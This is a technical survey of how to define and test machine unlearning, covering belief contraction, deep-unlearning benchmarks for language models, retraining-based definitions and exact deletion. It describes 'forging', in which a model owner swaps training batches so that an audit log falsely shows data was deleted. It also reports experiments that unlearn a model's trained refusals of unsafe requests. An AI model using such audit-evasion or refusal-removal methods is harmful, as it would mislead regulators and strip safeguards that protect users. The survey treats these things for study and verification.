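Contraction also has a more basic limit. Propositional logic with finitely many atomic sentences has only finitely many sentences that differ in meaning, so a program could store a table of the results of giving up each one. In *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024) call such logics finitary and examine contraction in logics that are not.

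Linear temporal logic, which engineers use to specify how software should behave over time, is non-finitary, meaning it can express infinitely many sentences, no two of which are equivalent. For example, its "next" operator lets it say that Mauricio swims tomorrow, in two days, in three days and so on. For a broad class of non-finitary logics, Klumpp and Ribeiro proved that infinitely many contraction functions satisfy the AGM postulates but cannot be computed by any program. Limiting which beliefs a system can express, a common way to make reasoning tractable, helps here only if it makes the logic finitary.

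Counting shows why we should expect such functions. The six basic postulates allow a separate choice of which worlds to admit for each non-equivalent sentence. If infinitely many sentences have at least two options each, there are as many contraction functions as infinite sequences of zeros and ones. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, which is a smaller infinity, so most of these functions have no program.

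Other contraction functions are computable even in a non-finitary logic. Klumpp and Ribeiro construct an infinite class of them for linear temporal logic that satisfy the basic six postulates and two more. Their method represents beliefs as a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an endless sequence of days and accepts it if the machine passes through certain states infinitely often. The accepted sequences are the histories that the agent considers possible. Contraction adds histories in which the unwanted belief is false, which a program can do by combining automata. The method depends on representing the agent's preferences among histories by a finite machine too. In a non-finitary logic, a specification that requires only the AGM postulates may therefore describe an operation that nobody can implement.

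### What a specification can require

The result of forgetting a symbol r in φ can be written as "for some truth value of r, φ", which is hardly longer than φ and has exactly the right consequences. Similarly, replacing "person" with a meaningless new name makes the ontology about mothers finite again. But both solutions leave the original information in storage. A specification that requires this information to disappear must rule out both, and then the required result may be too long to write or may not exist in the language at all.

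The specification should also include a way to check that the system meets it. Exact checks are feasible for small knowledge bases and for systems whose cases a program can go through one by one, such as some very small neural networks. For a large knowledge base, a tester may have to rely on a sample of questions, which can reveal a missing belief but can't establish that the system has kept everything it should.

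## A network's beliefs and what follows from them

The logical definitions all apply to a set of sentences, and a neural network doesn't contain one. To use them, a tester must first construct such a set from the network's answers or activations. The tester must decide which sentences to ask about, how to word the questions, how much confidence counts as belief, and how much reasoning from those beliefs to allow. Each decision can change whether r counts as forgotten.

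### Constructing a set of beliefs

Nobody can ask a network about every possible sentence. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) took their vocabulary from YAGO3-10, a public collection of facts that covers 37 relations and 123,182 entities, such as people and places. These could form about 560 billion simple statements, so the researchers asked only about entities close to the target fact in the collection. Their test would miss any belief about a person the collection omits.

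They worded all their questions with one template, which they chose for its accuracy on 370 true and 370 false statements. That accuracy is a reason to prefer the template, but it doesn't explain why other wordings get different answers. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) discusses one possible explanation. A language model learns from text by many people and may imitate whichever kind of author fits the context. If so, it has no single set of beliefs, and a new wording may bring out the beliefs of a different kind of author.

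Hase and colleagues also point out that a model can express confidence in two ways. It can give the answer "Mira" a probability of 80 per cent, or it can be certain to write "Mira, I am 80 per cent sure". An unlearning method may change one without changing the other, and nobody knows which better reflects what the model has learned. Wei and colleagues used the probabilities of three possible answers, "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". They counted a statement as believed if "Yes" was the most probable answer and the entropy of the three was at most one bit. The weakest belief that passes this test gives "Yes" and one other answer 50 per cent each.

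Any such threshold conflicts with the logical definition of a belief set. Suppose belief means a probability of at least 90 per cent, and the network gives p and q 92 per cent each and the rule 100 per cent. Each premise has an 8 per cent chance of being false, so the probability that both are true could be as low as 84 per cent, and so could the probability of r. The network would then believe p, q and the rule but not r, without breaking any law of probability. With ten premises at 92 per cent, the guaranteed minimum for the conclusion falls to 20 per cent. The sentences that pass a threshold therefore resemble a belief base more than a belief set.

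### Beliefs that do not fit together

Actual networks can also break the laws of probability. Hase and colleagues trained a small language model on artificial sentences in which some facts make others likely. For example, where someone studied affects their probable occupation. They then trained the model on one changed fact at a time and compared it with an ideal reasoner that had the same evidence. When the change should also have altered the most likely answer to a related question, the model always learned the new fact but answered the related question correctly only 1 per cent of the time. For instance, it learned that a woman had attended a different university but still gave her occupation as Hollywood producer when the evidence now favoured politician.

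The model had only 83 million weights and never learned what "not", "and" and "or" mean, so the 1 per cent figure is no guide to current systems. The suggested explanation is more general. Predicting text doesn't require a model to revise its beliefs, so there is little reason to expect a few more steps of the same kind of training to make it do so. So a network trained to lose r may keep p and q, and one trained to lose p may keep r, much like the belief base that lists r separately.

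Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for beliefs inside the network instead. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every activation in a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal marker that distinguishes sentences as true or false and that the model uses in producing its output. They set four standards for such a marker, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

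- Accuracy: it matches the truth on subjects where the model should be well informed.
- Coherence: it fits together across related sentences, so it doesn't mark both r and "not r" as true.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model's output depends on it.

The last standard separates a belief from information that is merely present. A probe might read r from a network's activations even though nothing the network does depends on r. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no representations that meet the standards. They think it would not be very useful to speak of a model's beliefs in that case.

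Flint (2021) draws a similar distinction for physical systems in general in *The accumulation of knowledge*. Flint argues that knowledge requires more than mutual information, which two things have if knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other. When a computer uses a camera to locate an object, light from the object also leaves microscopic traces on the computer's case. The case then carries information about the object's position, but not in a form the computer can use. Similarly, training on documents that state r may leave traces in a network's weights that an analyst could detect, even if the network can no longer produce r. Requiring that no information about r remain is therefore stricter than requiring that the network not believe r.

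### Deep unlearning

Despite these obstacles, researchers have turned one logical condition into a measure. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* treats a network's knowledge as a set K of simple facts, such as "Otto's mother is Mira", and adds a fixed set of rules 𝓡. The deductive closure Ω(K, 𝓡) is the smallest set that contains K and every fact that the rules derive from facts in the set. If U is the set of facts that an unlearning method removes, the method has *deeply* unlearned r if

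r ∉ Ω(K∖U, 𝓡)

where K∖U is what remains of K. If the method removes r but the remaining facts still yield it, the unlearning is superficial.

Ω is narrower than Cn because it contains only simple facts. It excludes "if r, then q", the conditional that restores q when a belief set regains r. Forgetting the symbol r keeps p and q but drops the rule that derives r from them. Here the rule can't be dropped, because whoever questions the network supplies it. Anyone who extracts p and q can work out r, so to forget r the network must also lose p or q.

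A removal set is *minimal* if removing only some of its facts would leave enough of K to yield r. If K is {p, q, r}, the minimal sets are {p, r} and {q, r}. Minimal sets can differ in size. Suppose K also contains "Ida is Otto's sister" and "Mira is Ida's mother", and there is a rule that siblings have the same mother. Removing p and r is no longer enough, because the facts about Ida yield p again. The minimal sets are now {q, r} and two sets of three, each consisting of p, r and one of the facts about Ida. This method is contraction on a belief base with the rules protected.

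*Recall* measures how much of a minimal set the method has removed, using whichever minimal set gives the best result:

recall = the largest value of |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*| over all minimal sets U\*

*Accuracy* is the share of facts outside that minimal set that the network still knows. If a method removes only r from {p, q, r}, its recall is 50 per cent and its accuracy 100 per cent, although r still follows from p and q. Recall reaches 100 per cent exactly when r can no longer be deduced, because any set of removals that blocks every derivation must contain a minimal set. A lower recall shows how much of the minimal set the method has removed, but r can still be deduced.

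For the test, the researchers invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 facts about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They also wrote 48 rules about families. They trained four language models on the facts and then tried to remove 55 of the family relationships, one at a time. Finding the best minimal set is NP-hard in general, so they used a random search, which found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts. The search can miss the best set, so the measured recall may be too low.

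They compared four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the target text less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes the text less probable but limits how far the model can move from the original. The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the target text and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. The fourth, named "Who's Harry Potter" after its first use, lowers the probability of tokens favoured by a copy trained in the same way.

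No method reached 80 per cent on both recall and accuracy. The best result at 80 per cent recall came from gradient ascent on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. After losing most of one minimal set, the model kept 77 per cent of everything else it had learned about these people. Gradient ascent lost little accuracy when it removed only the target, but deep unlearning of a single fact could require removing more than ten. The losses were concentrated among facts close to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept over 80 per cent of the biographical facts but only about 60 per cent of the family relationships.

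### Finding the supporting facts and cutting them

Facts about real people and places rarely come with a complete list of rules, so Wei and colleagues used a language model as a judge instead. They collected the statements that a network believed and that linked the two ends of the target fact in at most three steps. They gave these to OpenAI's o4-mini, told it to use no other knowledge, and had it rate from 0 to 5 how strongly the statements supported the target. By their definition, a network has forgotten the fact if the rating is no higher than a chosen limit γ.

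The researchers tried to remove 200 facts from each of two models with five methods. Taking related statements into account lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20 per cent in most settings, and by over 30 per cent in more than half of them. After unlearning, one network was no longer confident that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still believed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred the removed fact from these two statements. The statements make that fact likely but do not entail it, so the measure counts evidence as well as proof.

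The results then depend on the judge. On 50 facts, o4-mini's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students, but o4-mini sometimes missed multi-step inferences, and the students missed connections in collections of 50 to 100 statements.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* uses supporting facts to decide what to remove. Its method searches for chains of facts that connect the two ends of the target, and a language model discards the chains that don't support the target. The method then looks for a cut, which is a set of facts that includes at least one from every remaining chain, and selects the cut with the lowest total confidence. In the choice between p and q, it therefore removes q if the network is less confident of q. Gärdenfors's entrenchment ranking similarly determines which beliefs to give up in contraction, but he ranked beliefs by their usefulness in inquiry, and a network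 can be unsure of a very useful fact.

The search queries the network about each entity and also decodes its activations to find names missing from its answers. For Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, including the decoded names raised the share of targets with at least one supporting chain from 76 to 93 per cent. A tester who sees only outputs could therefore miss some of these chains.

The researchers selected 100 facts from the Harry Potter books for each of two models and removed them with five methods. The table gives the results for NPO combined with further training on facts the models should keep. The forgetting score has a maximum of 1, and "nearby answers" is the share of answers about related facts that stayed the same.

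| Facts removed | Gemma 4: forgetting | Gemma 4: nearby answers | Qwen3.5: forgetting | Qwen3.5: nearby answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.39 | 93% | 0.56 | 95% |
| Targets and all support found | 1.00 | 20% | 0.95 | 61% |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.58 | 84% | 0.88 | 89% |

Removing all the support can ruin a model. With plain gradient ascent, Gemma 4's scores for nearby answers and general reasoning fell to zero. The cut avoids most of the damage, but its forgetting scores are hard to interpret because they are averages over chains. If a method breaks nine of ten chains completely and leaves the tenth intact, it scores 0.9, yet anyone can still derive the target from the tenth. The paper's definition is stricter because it requires every chain's confidence to fall below a threshold. The average score for Qwen3.5 also dropped from 0.99 to 0.73 when the number of targets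 rose from 50 to 200.

### Reversed questions and other forms of inference

Deep unlearning concerns the facts from which the target follows. Two other benchmarks from 2026 test whether a network can still use the target itself when questioned about it indirectly.

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, took facts from two public knowledge graphs, Wikidata and ConceptNet, and wrote direct, reworded, reversed and multi-step questions about them. They used only the direct questions for unlearning. A score of 1 means that the model's answer has no words in common with the correct one. After gradient ascent, Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights, scored 0.985 on direct questions. Its score on reversed questions fell from 0.364 before unlearning to 0.322, which means it answered them slightly better even though it had lost the facts in the direct form. In the running example, such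 a network could fail on "Who is Lena's grandmother?" and still answer "Whose grandmother is Mira?"

Dahal and colleagues propose a method that suppresses the target answer while training the network to keep up to ten closely related facts. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method scored 1.000 on direct and multi-step questions and 0.725 on reversed ones. However, the facts it protects may include premises of the target. If it protected both p and q, which together imply the target, it would do well on their measure of retained knowledge but fail at deep unlearning.

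*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests six methods on three models, using questions that require six forms of inference. A chain question combines the target with another fact. For example, if the target is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, the question asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. An elimination question rules out every candidate but one, and a backward question requires inferring that a premise is false because its consequence is false. The table shows how far accuracy fell, as a percentage of its original level, on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model.

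| Method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72 | 83 | 33 | 89 |
| NPO | 72 | 61 | 31 | 27 |
| Task vector | 59 | 64 | 35 | 28 |
| Attention shifting | 6 | −16 | 71 | −44 |

A negative number means accuracy rose. The fourth method, which reduces the model's attention to important words in the target text, made the model better at backward questions. No form of inference was hardest for every method, so a test with only direct and chain questions could make a method look much more effective than it is.

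Part of the difference may come from the questions. If an elimination question lists the candidates, the answer may follow from the question alone, so a network that never knew the fact could get it right. The chain questions raise a more basic issue. Symbol forgetting lets a system that has lost r still conclude that Mira is over thirty. By that standard, a network that has forgotten Louis Joseph's country should still place his citizenship in Europe, but Qian and colleagues count that answer as a failure to forget. The answer is evidence that the network still knows the country only if the network has no separate belief about the continent.

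### How much reasoning to allow

Deep unlearning requires a network to forget more facts as the set of inference rules grows. The 48 rules of the family test cover eleven relations, but "grandmother" is not one of them, so they would never derive r from p and q, as any English speaker would. A questioner who also knows how surnames, ages and birthplaces tend to be related within families could treat many ordinary facts about Mira, Otto and Lena as support for r, and a network that had to lose all of them would know very little about the family. Weakly held beliefs add to the problem. When Wei and colleagues required more confidence before they counted a statement as believed, unlearning appeared more effective because the judge had fewer statements to reason from.

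Outside knowledge makes the demand even harder to meet. The judges in these tests are told to ignore it, but a real questioner has no reason to. If a public register says that Otto is Lena's father, the network has to lose p, because the questioner can get q from the register. If the register also says that Mira is Otto's mother, removing facts from the network can't stop a questioner from deriving r. A usable definition therefore has to specify what the questioner already knows or cover only what the network contributes.

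Even with fixed rules and no outside knowledge, the definition, like contraction, does not determine whether to remove p or q, and the choice affects later requests. Suppose Lena has a brother, Nils, and the network must later forget that Mira is his grandmother too. Removing p blocks both derivations, but if the network removed q the first time, it must now remove another fact. Choosing facts to remove for one target at a time can therefore remove more than choosing them for all targets together.

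One reply to the first of these problems is to limit the demand to a stated amount of reasoning. Let Ωₙ(K, 𝓡) contain the facts that the rules yield from K in at most n rounds, where each round may use the results of the previous ones. The network has forgotten r at budget n if

r ∉ Ωₙ(K∖U, 𝓡)

With n = 0 this is superficial unlearning, and without a limit it is deep unlearning. In the example with Ida, suppose the network loses only p and r. The first round restores p from the facts about Ida, and the second derives r from p and q. The network has forgotten r at a budget of one round but not at two. If a set of removals makes the network forget a fact at one budget, it also does so at every smaller budget, so a tester can report the largest budget at which the fact cannot be derived.

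The tests of real facts already use a budget, though a rougher one. Wei and colleagues capped chains at three links on the grounds that many reasoning tasks need only a few steps. If the only surviving connection ran from Mira to Ida, from Ida to a brother Karl, from Karl to Otto and from Otto to Lena, their search would miss it, although a patient person could find it. Hase and colleagues justify a limit on more principled grounds, arguing that a rational agent should not spend all its time and energy on keeping its beliefs coherent.

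A budget still leaves the choice between p and q arbitrary, and it makes forgetting relative to a particular reasoner. A claim that a network has forgotten a fact therefore has to specify the rules, the number of steps, the confidence threshold, the judge and the assumed outside knowledge. A stronger model may easily reconstruct a fact that o4-mini can't reconstruct from the network's remaining beliefs, so a network that passes the test now can fail it later without any change to its weights.

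## Matching a network trained without the data

The usual machine-learning definition of unlearning compares a network after unlearning with networks that never trained on the forget set. The definition does not mention beliefs, so applying it doesn't require choosing questions, thresholds or judges.

### Retraining as the standard

In the 2015 paper that introduced the term "machine unlearning", *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, Cao and Yang point out that systems constantly derive new data from old. For example, a member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for a TV show. News about the show kept appearing on the owner's phone, even after he deleted the search record. Cao and Yang wanted systems to undo every such effect, so that later operations run as if the data had never existed.

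Retraining from scratch achieves this, but slowly. One malicious-code detector took more than a day to retrain. Cao and Yang cut the time to less than a second by converting the learning algorithm into a form that uses the training examples only through a few sums. To remove an example, the system subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. A neural network trained in small steps has no such sums, because the effect of each step depends on the weights that earlier steps produced.

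Training also involves chance. It usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks, and there is no single network to match. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, therefore compared probability distributions over networks. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, A the training procedure and M the unlearning method. Unlearning is *exact* if, for every D and F,

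M(A(D), F, D) has the same distribution as A(D∖F)

where D∖F is the retain set. A network drawn from A(D∖F) is a retrained reference. The condition means that unlearning and retraining are equally likely to produce a network of any given description. Since retraining always meets it, Ginart and colleagues treat the problem as one of cost: how to get the same distribution with less computation.

### Allowing a small difference

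Exact unlearning usually takes too much computation for large networks, so most work accepts an approximation. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) show in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* why it is not enough for the new weights to be close to retrained ones. In their example, each training record has its own weight, which is zero if the record was absent from training. Suppose a removal method shrinks one of these weights from 5 to 0.001. The result is very close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees the nonzero weight can tell that the record was in the training data.

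Guo and colleagues instead limit how well any test can tell the two kinds of model apart, an idea they took from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect a published result. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues use, a method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set E of possible networks,

Pr[M(A(D), F, D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ E] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The factor e^ε limits the ratio between them, and δ allows a small additional difference. With both at zero, unlearning is exact.

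Suppose a tester receives a network and raises an alarm if it seems to be unlearned. Let E be the set of networks that trigger the alarm, and suppose 5 per cent of retrained networks trigger it by mistake. If ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, at most e^0.5 × 0.05 + 0.01, or about 9.2 per cent, of unlearned networks trigger it. If half of all the networks tested are unlearned, the probability that a given network is unlearned rises from 50 per cent to at most 65 per cent after an alarm.

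| ε (with δ = 0.01) | Highest detection rate at 5 per cent false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 9.2% |
| 1 | 14.6% |
| 2 | 37.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% |

A guarantee with ε = 3 is therefore almost worthless against this tester. (The last figure comes from the exchanged inequality, which is the stricter one there.)

Because E can be any set, the limit applies whether the tester asks questions, trains a probe or reads the weights. The guarantee is hard to confirm by experiment. A tester needs nearly 600 networks of each kind to reliably distinguish a rate of 5 per cent from one of 9.2 per cent, and the result covers only one set E. In practice, the guarantee has to come from a proof about the method. Guo and colleagues have such a proof for linear models. Their method makes a single correction to the weights, and random noise added during the original training hides the remaining error.

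Later definitions differ in what they compare. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) aims to limit the influence of someone's data on every part of a system. According to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), Neel and his co-authors distinguish a guarantee for the system's full internal state from a weaker one that covers only what the system publishes. Under the weaker guarantee, if the system keeps its training data to help with later deletions, its published network could match a retrained one while the document that states r stays on its disk.

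Sekhari and colleagues (2021) changed the other side of the comparison. As *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) explains, they compare the unlearned network with a network trained on the retain set and then put through the same unlearning method with a request to delete nothing. Because both networks pass through the method, one that always returned the same useless network would satisfy the definition perfectly. They therefore also measure *deletion capacity*, the largest number of examples a method can delete before the error on new cases rises above a chosen limit.

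### Deleting documents and losing facts

All these definitions concern data, not facts. If a belief base were the training data and Cn the training procedure, deleting r from {p, q, rule, r} would count as exact unlearning but not as contraction, because the system would still believe r, which follows from the other three.

A retrained reference may still learn r from the retain set. An unlearned network that outputs "I don't know" would then fail the definition because it had forgotten too much. The definition also permits the loss of facts unrelated to r. If the only document that mentions where Lena lives is in the forget set, the reference probably won't learn where she lives.

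Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling this operation *untraining*. Untraining may leave a network's answers unchanged, remove only its answers to the forgotten examples, or damage other answers as well, depending on how much the forget set influenced them. A network trained with differential privacy is the extreme case because no single record can have influenced it much, so leaving it unchanged already counts as untraining one record. The guarantee weakens as the number of records to forget grows. With ε = 0.5 per record, the standard bound for ten records is ε = 5.

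They reserve *unlearning* for removing a concept or behaviour when the forget set contains only some examples of it. The reference is a network trained without any examples of the concept, including those missing from the forget set. The two operations have the same target only if the forget set contains every example.

An experiment by Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues in *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) illustrates the difference. They gave an image classifier a backdoor, a hidden mark that makes the network misclassify any image bearing it. When they could identify only 10 per cent of the training images that had taught it this response, retraining without that 10 per cent left the attack working 76 to 100 per cent of the time. The retraining was perfect untraining, but the network had not unlearned the backdoor.

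The second definition depends on a complete set of examples, which Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge may be impossible to specify. An incomplete forget set could represent more than one concept. Some abilities, such as detecting edges in images, may come from so many different examples that no natural subset of the data accounts for them. Researchers working with someone else's language model often do not know what it was trained on, and their forget set may not have been in its training data at all.

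For r, the first difficulty is deciding which documents count as examples. If only documents that state r count, the reference may still infer r from p and q. If documents that state p or q also count, the reference loses both facts, although losing either would block the inference. A document could also support r without stating it, for instance by mentioning only that Mira went to her granddaughter's school play. So the definition gives an exact target once someone has chosen the documents, much as symbol forgetting does once someone has chosen the symbols.

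In *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) agree that researchers are confusing different problems but assign the word the other way round. They would keep "unlearning" for removing a precisely specified forget set, judged against retraining, and use terms such as "suppression", "editing" or "refusal" for the rest. They point out that a request to forget that Paris is the capital of France leaves open whether the model may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. They argue that someone has to set a policy on this, because no dataset determines the answer.

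They also argue that matching a retrained model can be the more demanding standard. Suppose a company trains a model on worked solutions to math problems that the company had no right to use, then makes the model fail on those problems. If the model still solves other hard problems because of what it learned from the solutions, their influence remains. Under the retraining standard, the model may keep this skill only if a model retrained without the solutions would also have it.

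### The case against retraining as the standard

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, reject the retrained reference altogether. They would rather have a model that trained on someone's data but comes with a guarantee not to reveal it than one that never trained on the data but may reveal private information about that person.

One of their reasons is that networks with similar weights can behave differently. If a model multiplies its input by two weights, 1,000 and b, then changing b by only 0.001 changes the output for an input of 1 by 1. This is a good objection to measuring the distance between weights, as Guo and colleagues had already found, but it does not apply to (ε, δ)-unlearning, because two procedures that produce nearly the same distribution of networks also produce nearly the same distribution of answers.

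Alkhatib and colleagues argue against methods with such guarantees by showing that one unlearned network relied on different parts of an image than a retrained one did. But two retrained networks may also differ in this way, so a single pair is weak evidence.

Their most important reason here is that a retrained model can still produce the unwanted output. This is true of r, so a closer approximation of r would not help. They instead propose statistical guarantees about outputs, such as a limit on how often a model reveals private information. Such a guarantee would address the fact directly and would not require a retrained network.

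But the methods they recommend estimate the limit from sample cases, so the limit holds only if later cases resemble the sample. A person trying to extract r can choose unusual questions. We would also learn little from the limit about what remains inside the network, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no test of outputs can show that the data are gone.

### The same weights with and without the data

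Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, raise a different problem, which is that the same weights can result from training with or without the forget set. Each training step uses a small batch of examples and moves the weights by the average of the changes that each example would produce on its own. If three examples would change a weight by 1, 3 and 5, the step changes it by 3. A batch whose examples would change it by 2, 3 and 4 has the same effect.

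An owner who doesn't want to retrain can exploit this. Suppose a regulator demands the training log, which lists the batches and the weights after each step, and recomputes the steps to check them. The owner replaces each batch that contains the deleted document with a batch without it that moves the weights in almost the same way. The weights never change, but the log now describes training without the document. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

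Thudi and colleagues use the analogy of a Lego castle built with blocks borrowed from friends. When one friend wants a block back, the builder can hand over an identical block from another friend and leave the castle as it is. The researchers proved that suitable replacement batches exist under realistic assumptions about how the data were collected, and found some for standard models and datasets.

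Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure. This rules out definitions that classify individual sets of weights as unlearned or not, because the same weights could be both. The comparison of distributions still works, since it never applied to a single network. One network does not show which procedure produced it, just as rolling one six does not show whether a die is loaded. They accept that methods like that of Guo and colleagues offer real guarantees, but someone must still verify that the owner ran the method.

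Later work disputes how easy forging is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the small differences that arise when honest people repeat the same training step, for example because hardware adds numbers in a different order. Existing forgeries often left errors several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who set the tolerance by the differences between honest runs would catch them.

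In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved that usable replacements make up a tiny proportion of all possible data. For a single example, the bound on their volume is proportional to τ^((d−k)/2), where τ is the tolerance, d is the number of values that describe an example, and k is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − k is 20, reducing the tolerance to a tenth reduces the bound by a factor of ten billion. A forger searches for replacements instead of drawing them at random, but Dixit and colleagues argue that the replacements would look unusual enough for a statistical test to detect.

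Both results help a verifier who has the training log, but neither lets anyone establish from the weights alone that a network has unlearned something. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes to check the unlearning procedure with cryptography. The owner would have to select batches using publicly verifiable random numbers, and so could not pick convenient ones. The owner would also have to prove, without revealing the data, whether any example in a batch has an effect on the weights suspiciously similar to that of the deleted example.

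### Methods that see only the network and the forget set

Many practical methods for language models use only the existing network and the forget set, because going through the retain set again would take too much compute. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that such methods cannot, in general, both come close to retraining and leave a useful model.

The proof uses several training sets that produce almost the same distribution of networks but different retrained references once the same forget set is removed. For example, suppose two training sets both contain a town register that states r. The first also contains a newspaper article that states r, while the second contains nothing else that supports it. Assume that training on either set produces the same distribution of networks, all of which know r. If the town withdraws the register, the first reference should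 still know r and the second should not. An unlearning method given only the network and the register cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must do the same thing in both.

We can calculate how far the method must fall short. Suppose that 99 per cent of retrained networks know r in the first case and 1 per cent in the second. Whatever the method does, either at least half of its networks know r or at least half do not. So in one of the two cases, an outcome that occurs in 1 per cent of retrained networks occurs in at least 50 per cent of the method's networks. With δ = 0.01, this requires e^ε to be at least 49, so ε must be at least 3.9. To do better, the method needs information about whether anything else in the training data supports r.

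The order of training causes further trouble. Developers usually train a language model in stages, for example on general text first and then on examples of good answers. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, consider two models that went through the same stages in different orders. They apply the same unlearning method to both, and this method computes its weight changes from the forget set alone.

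Their theorem concerns gradient ascent on a linear model with more weights than it needs. Each step multiplies part of the difference between the two models by a factor greater than one. If the factor is 1.1, that part is 117 times as large after 50 steps. The models' predictions eventually move so far apart that they cannot both be close to the same reference. Giving each model its own reference, retrained in the matching order, would not help for long, because the two references stay a fixed distance apart while the distance between the models keeps growing.

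Running gradient ascent for that long usually ruins a language model, so Yu and colleagues also tested short runs. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on four datasets, one of which taught the models to refuse unsafe requests, changing only that dataset's place in the training order. They then tried to make the models unlearn the refusals. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the model had learned refusals first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. Models were generally slowest to unlearn what they had learned most recently. The effect of unlearning on accuracy in school mathematics also differed by more than 20 per cent depending on the training order.

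The title of Yu and colleagues' paper is broader than its result. They show that a method that ignores both the retain set and the order of training cannot be relied on to match retraining. They exclude methods that use the retain set, prepare for unlearning during training, or offer a formal guarantee under stronger assumptions.

### Exact deletion and what it reveals

Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that exact unlearning can take little computation if developers design the model for it. Their December 2026 paper extends Cao and Yang's idea of storing sums. Fixed filters, which people designed before seeing any data, turn each image into a list of numbers. A formula then gives the remaining weights from sums over the training images, so deleting an image means subtracting its share from those sums and applying the formula again.

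The system also picks the best of several settings and labels some images for itself, which makes forgetting harder because a deletion could change either choice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate how far a deletion can shift the scores behind each choice. If the winning option leads by more than that, the choice stands, so the system rechecks only the close cases. In 2,400 deletion requests on three datasets, the result matched full retraining every time, apart from rounding errors.

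This works only because the training differs so much from that of an ordinary network. With hand-designed filters, the model correctly classified 49 per cent of images on CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten categories. Replacing the filters with an existing neural network raised accuracy to 98 per cent, but the guarantee then no longer covered the images used to train that network.

Exact deletion can still reveal the deleted data to someone who kept the old model. Suppose a database publishes only the average age of its members, and the average falls from 40 to 38 when one of ten members leaves. The deletion is exact, because the new average is what it would have been if that person had never joined. But someone who knows both averages and the number of members can work out that the person was 58, since the total fell from 400 to 342.

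To measure this leak, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained 256 small models and deleted a random tenth of the data from each. An attacker who saw only the new model could identify the deleted records no better than by chance. When comparing a deleted record with one that had not been deleted, an attacker who saw both the original and new models gave the deleted record a higher score 89 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the data. The researchers deliberately overfitted the models so that there would be something to leak, and a model that depended less on individual records should reveal less.

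The definition permits this leak because it compares the new network only with a retrained one, not with the old one. Ginart and colleagues had noted that even an algorithm that gave no privacy, because it published its entire dataset, could support exact deletion. For r, some leak is unavoidable if forgetting changes the answer. Anyone who asked both networks who Lena's grandmother is would get "Mira" from the old one and a different answer from the new one, and could infer that somebody had wanted "Mira" removed.

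### Traces near the forgotten examples

Even without the old network, a tester may find traces of the forget set by trying inputs that differ slightly from those in it. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, changed the images in a forget set so slightly that a person would not notice. Some unlearned networks still recognised altered images that retrained networks got wrong. They call this *residual knowledge*, and on CIFAR-10 they found it for more than 7 per cent of the forgotten images.

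Unlearned networks show evidence of a trace if they recognise altered images more often than retrained networks do, as they have been found to. A single disagreement isn't enough, because two retrained networks can also disagree about an altered image. A method with small ε and δ would limit how often this test, like any other, could tell unlearned networks from retrained ones. If the test can reliably tell them apart, the method doesn't have small ε and δ, even if the networks' answers on the original images match.

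Hsu and colleagues also prove that, when the inputs have many dimensions, as images do, the two networks will disagree somewhere near a given example with at least a certain probability. The result is weak because it assumes that the networks agree on at most half of all possible inputs, most of which look nothing like real images. Even under that assumption, the guaranteed probability is at most about 5 per cent for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01.

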